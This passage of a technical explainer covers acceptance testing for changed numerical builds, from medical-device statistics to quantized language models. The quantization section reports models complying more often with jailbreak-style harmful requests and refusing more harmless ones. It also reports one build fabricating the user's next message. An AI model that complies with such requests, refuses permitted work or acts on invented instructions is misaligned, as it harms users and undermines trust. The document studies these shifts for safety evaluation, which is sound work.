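The *standard error* measures how much the change would typically vary from sample to sample, and the factor 1.645 gives a one-sided confidence level of 95%. Here the standard error is √(20 − 0.016) / 1,000, or 0.45 points, so the lower limit is −0.4 − 1.645 × 0.45, or about −1.1 points. The target passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1 point. Medical trials often use 97.5% confidence instead, which lowers the limit to about −1.3 points but doesn't change either result.

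Failing with the 1-point margin shows that 1,000 patients are too few to rule out a loss of more than 1 point of sensitivity, not that the target has lost that much. The opposite mistake, treating a non-significant difference as evidence that no such loss occurred, is more common. McNemar's test, the usual test of whether losses and gains differ by more than chance, gives a p-value of 0.50 here. A report could therefore truthfully state that it found "no significant difference", although the same data do not rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

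The pairing makes the comparison much more precise. If 900 of 1,000 patients in one group and 896 of 1,000 in a different group had been detected, the lower limit would be about −2.6 points, because the groups might differ in how hard their disease is to see. With the same patients in both groups, only the 20 changed detections add uncertainty. This is also why the number of decision flips matters, even when losses and gains nearly cancel:

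| Lost | Gained | Change | Lower limit | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.7 | Pass | Pass |
| 12 | 8 | −0.4 | −1.1 | Pass | Fail |
| 52 | 48 | −0.4 | −2.0 (just below) | Fail | Fail |

Quantized models can therefore need larger tests than careful 32-bit conversions. In Rane's measurements, 8-bit image models that kept their accuracy still changed up to 4.1% of labels. If a medical model changed 41 detections per 1,000 diseased patients and lost as many as it gained, the lower confidence limit for its change in sensitivity would be just below −1 point, so it would fail with the 1-point margin.

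Engineers can estimate how many patients they need before they start the test. If 2% of detections change and the true sensitivity stays the same, about 1,240 diseased patients give an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin. If the true sensitivity falls by 0.4 points, they need about 3,400 for the same chance.

Diagnosing that many patients takes a lot of work, but a paired comparison can reduce it. A patient for whom both implementations give the same answer counts as neither a loss nor a gain. In a large archive, experts therefore only have to examine the cases where the answers differ, plus a sample of the rest to estimate how many patients have the disease. The experts should not know which implementation gave which answer.

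An overall change of −0.4 points can also hide a serious loss in a small group. Suppose all 12 lost detections come from 100 patients whose hospital uses an older scanner, and all the gains come from other patients. Sensitivity has then fallen by 12 points for those 100 patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider groups defined by factors such as age, sex, ethnicity and disease severity when they prepare a plan. A doctor should also review every lost detection, since 12 missed early tumours may matter more than 8 newly detected advanced ones.

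### Critical changes and the rule of three

Some changes are so dangerous that the manufacturer will not accept even one in its test, such as a large bleed that the reference detects but the target classifies as normal. The manufacturer has to define these *critical changes* before the test and count them separately, because a few of them hardly affect the overall sensitivity.

Finding none does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no critical change in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

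(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With no critical change in 3,000 independent cases, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. If hospitals use the product on a million cases a year, a rate below that limit could mean up to about 1,000 critical changes a year. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the manufacturer would need 300,000 cases without a critical change.

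The cases have to be independent. If the 3,000 cases are image slices from 100 patients, 30 from each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases, for which the limit is 3%. A critical change also has to be possible in each case. If only 300 of the 3,000 patients have a large bleed, the limit on the share of large bleeds that the target newly misses is 3 / 300, or 1%.

If one critical change occurs in 3,000 cases, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%. The manufacturer should still investigate the case, because its cause may affect many other patients. For instance, a wrongly converted layer could fail on every scan of a certain size.

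The FDA's 2017 guidance says that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics cannot determine their probability. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. The rule of three avoids part of this objection because it puts an upper limit on how often patients' scans will trigger a failure, and patients do vary at random. But the limit holds only while new patients resemble those in the test. A hospital with a different scanner could produce scans that trigger the same failure every time.

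### Brain measurements that changed with the operating system

Medical researchers have seen for years that the same analysis can give different results on different computers. FreeSurfer is a widely used program that measures the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, on MRI scans. Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) ran it on the same 30 scans with different program versions, computers and operating systems, in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version on Anatomical Volume and Cortical Thickness Measurements*.

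Volumes differed by 8.8% on average, and thickness by 2.8%, between a new major version of the program and the two before it. Differences between an Apple and a Hewlett-Packard computer, or between two versions of Apple's operating system, were about half as large. These differences were similar in size to the effects researchers look for in diseases such as dementia. Gronenschild and colleagues advised researchers not to change the program version, operating system or type of computer during a study.

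In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015) ran three brain-imaging packages on different versions of Linux. They traced differences in the results to single-precision mathematical functions, whose implementation varies between operating systems. Short analyses hardly changed, but in longer ones the small differences built up. When one package outlined structures deep in the brain, most outlines from different systems overlapped by more than 0.9 on the Dice scale, where 1 is a perfect match. The lowest score was 0.59, at which two outlines of equal size share 59% of their volume.

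These were conventional programs, which often work by repeatedly adjusting an estimate, so an early difference can change the final answer. Neural networks may be more stable. In *Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis*, Gonzalez Pepe and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the rounding in both kinds of software. When they repeatedly outlined structures across the whole brain, the average Dice overlap between outlines was 0.99 for a neural network and 0.92 for FreeSurfer, a conventional program.

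### Setting the tolerance from numerical noise

Chatelain, Tetrel and colleagues (2023) based an acceptance test on such variation in *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests and its application to neuroimaging*. They run the reference version many times with *random rounding*, which rounds calculations up or down at random instead of to the nearest number. The spread of the outputs shows how much rounding alone can change them, and they use it as the tolerance for a new version.

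Suppose 30 such runs give an average hippocampal volume of 3,500 mm³, with a standard deviation of 10 mm³. If the tolerance is two standard deviations, or 20 mm³, a target that gives 3,515 mm³ passes and one that gives 3,560 mm³ fails. A less stable measurement would get a wider tolerance because its standard deviation would be larger.

Random rounding shows how much the answer could change on a platform that rounds differently, even if the reference always gives the same answer. The ordinary repeated runs behind SOL-ExecBench's tolerances don't show this. Chatelain and colleagues tried their test on fMRIPrep, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis. The test detected subtle updates to the image-processing methods and accepted purely numerical variation in the reference version.

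The tolerance test shows only that a difference is within the software's normal variation, and a difference that small can still harm patients. A less numerically stable reference also gets a wider tolerance, which makes the test easier to pass. Similarly, radiotherapy clinics with poorer track records get looser action limits.

Normal noise could mislead a doctor who is tracking the size of a patient's hippocampus. *A meta-analysis of hippocampal atrophy rates in Alzheimer's disease* (Barnes et al., 2009) found that the hippocampus shrinks by about 4.7% a year in people with Alzheimer's disease and 1.4% in healthy people of similar age. Suppose a healthy patient's volume falls from 3,500 to 3,451 mm³ in a year, but the hospital has meanwhile switched to an operating system that gives volumes 3% lower. The second scan then reads 3,347 mm³, an apparent loss of 4.4%, which looks much more like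 Alzheimer's disease than healthy ageing. The new system still passes the stability test if random rounding also moves the reference's results by 3%.

Reprocessing the first scan on the new system would remove most of this error if the shift is the same for both scans, but would not help if the shift varies at random from scan to scan.

Manufacturers therefore need a clinical limit as well as a measurement of the noise. Suppose doctors decide that an error of 0.5% in the volume is harmless. If numerical noise rarely exceeds 0.1%, the manufacturer can set the tolerance between these values, for example at 0.2%, and investigate any larger difference before it becomes dangerous. If the noise often reaches 2%, a tolerance wide enough to allow for it would also accept errors above the clinical limit. The reference model is then too unstable for that use, and the manufacturer has to make its calculations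 more stable before porting it.

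## Testing language models whose numerical precision has changed

A brain volume that changes by 0.1% is still almost the same measurement, but one changed token in a language model's reply can alter everything after it, as the answers about Richard Feynman showed.

Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the evaluated model. People usually check only that such a copy is still capable, and assume that it refuses the same requests as the original.

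### How one changed token alters a reply

Suppose a model has begun its reply with "I". The reference gives "can" a score of 8.31 and "cannot" a score of 8.29. The target gives "can" 8.30 and "cannot" 8.31, so neither score has changed by more than 0.02. The reference continues with "can" and the target with "cannot".

Once the two implementations choose different words, they have different inputs. The tolerance of 0.02 then no longer applies, because it limits the difference between their scores for the same text. The two texts go from identical to differing by a whole word in one step, whereas the gap between the two cars in the lane-keeping example grew a little at each step.

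A longer reply is more likely to contain a changed token. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of changing, a reply of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one change, and a reply of 2,000 tokens has an 86% chance.

*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared two ways of building a *key-value cache*, the store of intermediate results for earlier tokens that the software keeps while a model writes. The software can build this cache one token at a time or recompute it from the finished text in one pass, and the two methods round differently. The experimenters selected 24 cases in which the continuations had diverged and eight in which they had not. In all 32, both caches led to the same next token, so a test that compared only that token would have missed every divergence.

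They then swapped the caches. In all 24 diverging cases, the model wrote the continuation that belonged to the cache it received, so the differences between the caches were enough to determine which of the two texts it wrote.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes a changed text from a changed result, because a different text can still be a good answer. It compared answers to the same school mathematics problems with and without *prefix caching*, which reuses stored results when prompts begin with the same text. The wording changed on 34% to 47% of prompts, but the average change in accuracy was small compared with the variation between sets of 200 problems.

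*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) extends this to agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Reusing a cache changed what the agents did. Some tasks went from success to failure and others the reverse, but average accuracy did not detectably change. Quantizing the weights increased the divergence, although the study measured this with only one of its two serving programs.

Counting changed replies is therefore a poor acceptance test, because it would reject nearly every target. Engineers need to know whether the changes lean in one direction, such as towards more harmful answers.

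### A paired test with a null build

Kaya compared three small chat models (3 to 4 billion parameters) to their 4-bit versions. Each build received the same prompts and always generated the highest-scoring token. Kaya then used a separate language model to judge whether each reply followed the prompt. Kaya set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, and recorded them in dated entries in a private repository.

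Two builds counted as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between their compliance rates lay within 5 percentage points of zero. The same paired comparison is used for medical devices.

Kaya also tested an 8-bit version of each model as a *null build*, a build whose numerical change should be too small to affect behaviour. A null build shows how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. On 562 harmful requests, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's token for token. The judgement of whether the reply complied changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of requests, but changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the compliance rate moved by at most 1.2 points. Every confidence interval for the change in that rate included zero.

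The clearest 4-bit result comes from Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya tested it on 400 harmful requests, worded to get past a model's refusals, that had played no part in finding the effect. The published figures give this table:

| | 4-bit version complies | 4-bit version does not |
|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 126 | 54 |
| Original does not | 13 | 207 |

The original complied with 180 requests (45.0%) and the 4-bit version with 139 (34.8%), a fall of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 8-bit version complied 1.3 points less often than the original, with an interval from 3.8 points less to 1.0 point more. It passes because this interval lies within the 5-point margin.

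The 4-bit version complied with fewer harmful requests, but it seems to have become more reluctant about their style of writing rather than better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2% on 210 harmless requests written in a similar style, and hardly changed on 250 plainly worded harmless requests. Kaya had not planned the comparison on the 210 requests in advance, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

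In a different setting, Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit version complied with 24.2% of the 562 harmful requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written which reply. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose by 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Both methods found a rise, but its size is very uncertain. On the set of 400 requests where Llama's compliance changed, Qwen2.5-3B's did not change significantly.

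The results for the third model, Qwen3-4B, show why the final test needs fresh prompts. On a first set of 200 requests, its 4-bit version complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On 400 fresh requests, the rise was 3.8 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.5, and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The lack of a significant change does not establish equivalence. A team using a 5-point margin still could not accept this build, because the interval extends beyond 5 points.

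These results cover only particular builds of three small models. The replies stopped after 128 tokens, and the model that judged them was itself a 4-bit copy. When Kaya let a sample of the replies run three times as long, both shifts remained.

### Errors of equal size with different effects

Kaya's next experiment is directly relevant to numerical tolerances. Rounding a model to 4 bits adds a small error to every weight. The shift in behaviour could come from the particular pattern of this error or from its size alone, in which case any error that large would cause the same shift.

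To find out, Kaya built six versions of each of the two shifted models with random errors of the same size as the real ones. Three used the real errors in shuffled order and three used random noise. In this experiment, size means the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each row of weights. Other versions reversed the sign of the real error, halved it or doubled it. The changes in compliance, in percentage points, were:

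| Error in the weights | Llama-3.2-3B, 400 requests | Qwen2.5-3B, 562 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Six random errors, same size | −7.3 to +6.5, average −1.1 | −2.5 to +2.7, average +0.4 |
| Real error, sign reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Twice the real error | −17.8 | +10.7 |

A tolerance on the size of the weight error would either accept or reject all the builds in the first three rows, even though their effects on Llama's compliance range from a 10.3-point decrease to a 6.5-point increase. A limit strict enough to reject the real error would also reject random errors that changed almost nothing. Halving the permitted error would not be enough, since the half-size error still shifted Llama's compliance by more than 5 points.

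The random versions are a small sample. For Llama, the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, so the exact arrangement of the errors may not explain the whole shift. This still doesn't support a limit on error size, because the six random errors had very different effects.

Measuring the error in a model's output does not reliably show how much its behavior has shifted. Kaya calculated how much less probable the original model's harmless replies were under each build, in *nats* per token. A nat is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm of a probability. Llama's 4-bit version lost 0.038 nats per token, the least of the three models, but had the largest shift on the 400 requests. With half the error, Llama lost only 0.005 nats per token, which a routine check would probably miss. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, caused the largest loss in every model. It lowered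 Llama's compliance by 16.0 points but hardly changed Qwen2.5-3B's on the 562 requests.

The number of bits per weight doesn't reliably predict the size of the shift either. AWQ is a quantization method that uses sample text to decide how to round. Kaya's AWQ builds used exactly as many bits per weight as the default 4-bit builds, but they reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift, at +4.8 points, and almost none of Llama's, at +1.0.

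A small enough output error would still limit behaviour, and it is possible to work out how small. Suppose the target changes the log-probability of every token by at most ε nats, whatever text came before. A reply of n tokens has a log-probability equal to the sum of n such terms, so it changes by at most nε. Adding up all the replies that count as harmful gives

P(harmful reply from target) ≤ e^(nε) × P(harmful reply from reference)

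This bound holds if both implementations draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. For a reply of 500 tokens and an ε of 0.00001, the rate of harmful replies can rise by at most 0.5% of its previous value. For 128 tokens and an ε of 0.038, the rate could become about 130 times higher, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Llama's loss of 0.038 is an average, so the largest change for a single token must be at least that big.

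The bound also requires a limit on ε that holds for every possible text, which nobody can establish from a sample. Equivalence proofs exist for small networks but not for models of this size.

The same reasoning helps explain why 8-bit versions change so little. When the weights are grouped in the same way, 8-bit rounding errors are about 17 times smaller than 4-bit ones. Kaya found that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the error. If this holds for smaller errors, even an 8-bit error with the same pattern as Llama's 4-bit error would shift compliance by less than one point. Higher precision therefore lowers the risk, but Kaya did not test whether the proportionality holds for errors this small.

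### Stable quality scores with fewer refusals

Many teams check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety only if the quality has dropped. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined this practice on 51 combinations of six models and several number formats. Six combinations were baselines and the other 45 were changed builds. The experiment nominally used 735 prompts per build to measure quality and 468 to measure safety.

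Kadadekar looked for builds whose quality fell by no more than 2 points while their rate of refusing harmful requests fell by at least 10. There were nine:

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
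| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The quality score in the table, BERTScore, measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. GPTQ is another method that uses sample text when rounding the weights. A team that looked only at the third column would have approved all nine builds.

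Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so a team could not use one formula for all models to estimate the change in safety from the change in quality.

Among the 16 higher-precision builds, stored at roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points according to the AI judge. Kadadekar still treats 5 bits as a level for review rather than automatic approval. The study did not include a formal equivalence test, so it does not establish that the changes in these builds fell within any particular margin.

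The study has other limits. Its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, and it covers single English prompts, not conversations. Only AI models judged the replies. A second, stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 items, and using its labels did not remove any build from the list, though both judges could still misjudge the same replies.

Kadadekar and Kaya reached opposite results for the same model. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 20.9 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with them 5.2 percentage points less often. They made their versions with different software and tested them with different prompts. Kaya suggests that audits disagree partly because each version has its own rounding error. Neither study therefore supports a claim as broad as "4-bit Llama is less safe."

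In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also found that refusals can change more than accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on US medical licensing questions from 59.6% to 58.9% and its refusal rate on 450 harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%.

That fall is 6.6 percentage points, which Twagirayezu and Mitra report as 17.8% because they express every change relative to the original score. They do not report paired results. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of less than half a point to about 13 points. Counting the individual requests that changed would probably narrow that interval.

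The paper calls the 8-bit versions universally safe, but its data don't fully support that claim. The largest loss it cites is 1.9%, but that figure excludes a test of open-ended medical conversations in which one 8-bit model scored 3.5% lower. The models graded their own answers in that test, so a change in score could come from the answers or the grading. The 26.8% drop in one 4-bit model's score on emergencies is based on only 19 cases.

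Some of the accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. On a second exam with four options per question, two of the 16-bit models scored 17.8% and 21.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The software may have misread some of their answers.

In one study, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.1% on the licensing questions when the sample text used for quantization was general text, and 26.9% when it was medical exam questions. The original model, the method and the number of bits were the same. Approval of one build therefore does not extend to another made with different sample text.

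Kadadekar tried to find the dangerous builds without a full behaviour test by measuring a direction in each model's internal numbers that is associated with refusal. The cosine similarity between this direction and the original model's, where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.97 in every quantized build examined, including the dangerous ones. A screen based on changes in the wording of refusals did better, flagging all nine builds in the table. But Kadadekar designed the screen on these same builds, so its success on new ones is unknown. It can also only identify builds that need testing and can't show that a build is safe.

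### Behaviour that short tests do not reach

Most safety benchmarks test short responses, such as a refusal or a choice between options. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, added open-ended questions in eight languages, where a model could volunteer a stereotype. Ferrara tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits down to about one bit per weight. The refusal rate for directly harmful requests stayed near 98% throughout, and accuracy on a multiple-choice bias test stayed near 97%, but an independent AI judge found a stereotype in about a quarter of the open-ended answers.

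This shows that the short tests miss a problem, but not that quantization caused it. The independent judge did not score the 16-bit original, and its rates were 23.8% at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit. A smaller judge from the same family as the tested model gave much lower rates, which rose at each step from 4.2% to 7.8%. Ferrara treats this rise as provisional. A second benchmark gives it some support, as the share of answers the independent judge rated as biased rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits.

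Ferrara attributes the contrast to differences in decision margins. Developers train models directly to refuse openly harmful requests, so "refuse" may win by a margin that rounding rarely overcomes. They have not usually trained models to avoid volunteering stereotypes in long answers, so that choice may be closer. This explanation fits the results, but Ferrara does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, a strong result on refusals provides little assurance about behaviour with narrower margins.

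Multiple-choice answers can change too when engineers count them one by one. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions whose text does not contain the answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each of five precisions. Rath and Maliakkal then took the questions on which the 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotype, and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer from the quantized version:

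| Precision | Questions with a new stereotyped answer |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| 6-bit | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| 4-bit | 2.2% to 5.6% |
| 3-bit | 6.0% to 21.1% |

This measure counts only changes for the worse, and rerunning the original model with different random choices could also produce some of these changes. The 8-bit row gives a rough idea of how often that happens. In each model, the 4-bit rate was at least six times higher than the 8-bit rate.

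The usual check, *perplexity*, would have ranked the models incorrectly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. At 3 bits, it rose less for Mistral-7B than for Qwen2.5-7B (10.2% against 27.5%), but Mistral gave new stereotyped answers on more of the questions (17.7% against 6.0%).

Long inputs can expose other failures. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) quantized the key-value cache instead of the weights. On a benchmark of 600 questions, all of its formats scored within 0.6 points of the 16-bit cache. On a retrieval test of about 120,000 tokens with another model, most 4-bit formats lost 6 to 12 points, and one lost 45 to 50. A team whose users upload whole books would need the retrieval test.

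Kaya found that Qwen2.5-3B in the MXFP4 format sometimes did not stop at the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts and never in the other builds tested. A refusal test is not designed to detect this failure, and the same build had shown almost no shift in harmful compliance. Engineers should also read a sample of ordinary replies in full, because an agent that acts on an instruction its user never gave could do real damage.

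### Precision faults in the serving software

Ferrara notes that the precision of a model's matrix multiplications can depend on the serving software, even when the weight files are identical. An update to that software can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

Anthropic described a case of this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), which covers faults that lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to out-of-place tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English prompt.

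The third fault was a precision mismatch on Google's TPU chips. The model calculated the probabilities of the next token in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits because the hardware handles 32-bit numbers natively. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could then identify different ones, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. The individual numbers were nearly the same, and some were more precise than before. The fault occurred because the software compared numbers it had rounded differently, as in the consistent comparison problem.

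Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which can hide a fault in an average score. Anthropic responded by planning more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems. A test on a development server would not have detected a request that the production system sent to the wrong machine.

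A numerical tolerance helps detect this kind of fault. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment whose software reused a key-value cache to save time. As a check, it recalculated a random sample of results without the cache and required the log-probabilities to agree to within 0.001 nats, a difference of about 0.1% in the probability. It also rejected infinite values and positive log-probabilities, since a positive one would mean a probability above 100%. This check can expose a broken calculation, but passing it shows little about how a quantized model behaves.

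### A procedure for accepting a changed build

These studies support the following order of work:

1. Fix the exact build that users will receive: the weight file, the cache format, the serving software, the chip and the settings for choosing tokens.
2. Run a tolerance test to find gross faults. One of Kaya's GPTQ builds lost 9.3 nats per token, so there was no need to test its behaviour.
3. List the behaviours that matter and set an equivalence margin for each before seeing any results.
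4. Collect fresh prompts for each behaviour. Include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, open-ended questions and inputs as long as the users' own.
5. Give the same prompts to the original, the new build and a null build, and let the replies finish.
6. Have somebody judge the replies without knowing which build wrote them.
7. Accept the new build only if the confidence interval for each behaviour stays within its margin.

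*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. Engineers should record the measured bits per weight and a fingerprint of the file, because the name of a format is not a sufficient record. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara measured a "4-bit" build at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build at 2.8. The measured figures are higher than the nominal ones because some parts of the model keep a higher precision.

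The margins for harmful answers and for refusals of harmless requests should differ because the two errors have different consequences. If users send 1,000 dangerous requests a day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 20 more harmful answers a day. Refusing a harmless request usually does the user less harm, so a wider margin may be reasonable for refusals, except in a service where people ask about medicines or emergencies.

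A smaller margin needs more prompts. For a one-sided test at 95% confidence, with a margin m and a share d of prompts on which the judgement changes, engineers need about

n = 6.2 × d / m²

prompts for an 80% chance of passing when the true rate has not changed. In Kaya's test of 562 requests, d was about 10% for the 8-bit version of Llama and 18% for the 4-bit one. With those values, three example margins require:

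| Behaviour | Largest accepted rise | Prompts if 10% of judgements change | Prompts if 18% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 2 points | 1,550 | 2,800 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 3 points | 690 | 1,240 |
| Volunteering stereotypes | 5 points | 250 | 450 |

Testing more behaviours makes a good build more likely to fail at least one test by chance, so a team with many tests needs more prompts for each. It does not make a bad build easier to accept, because a build has to pass every test.

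The null build shows whether the test works. If the null build stays within the margin and the new build does not, the new build has probably changed or the test needs more prompts. If the null build also falls outside the margin, the cause may be too few prompts, an unreliable judge or a fault in the serving software, and the team should find the cause before drawing conclusions about the new build. An 8-bit version is a suitable null build for testing a 4-bit version, but for testing an 8-bit version, a second run of the original with a different batch size or cache setting is better.

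If users receive randomly chosen tokens, testers also need to run the original a second time with the same settings, because random sampling alone can cause disagreement. In Kaya's experiment, two such runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, only slightly less than the 19.4% on which the original and the 4-bit version disagreed.

Agents vary even more between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that the success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a margin of 2 points is meaningless if each build has run only once. *FlagRot* (2026) compared a quantized cache with a rerun of the 16-bit model, and on one set of software tasks the rerun scored 3.0 points lower than the first run. A 4-bit cache stayed within the spread of the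 reruns while an 8-bit one fell below it, though one or two reruns give only a rough estimate of that spread.

For agents and long reasoning tasks, engineers should run each task several times on both builds and compare the averages for each task. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding* does this and then applies a *permutation test*, which repeatedly swaps the two builds' averages at random within each task and counts how often the swaps produce a difference as large as the real one. The study treats a difference of up to 3 points between single runs as no evidence in either direction. To decide whether to accept the new build, engineers still need a confidence interval to compare with the margin.

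The judge should be tested too. Kaya's AI judge rated 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies to the 562 requests as harmful, while the human labels implied 38.3%. The two disagreed most on replies cut off by the 128-token limit, which is why replies should be allowed to finish. In Kadadekar's study, simple word matching and an AI judge differed by 65 points on the refusal rate of one build. People should label every pair of replies on which the builds seem to differ. They should also label a random sample of the rest, because a judge that misses the same harm in both builds will make them look equivalent.

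This testing can be practical for small models. Kaya ran the whole study, with dozens of builds, in about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. An agent that works for an hour on each task takes far longer to test. A team that can't do enough runs for its margin can keep the original precision or choose an 8-bit version. The 8-bit version still needs the same test, with as many prompts as the team can run.
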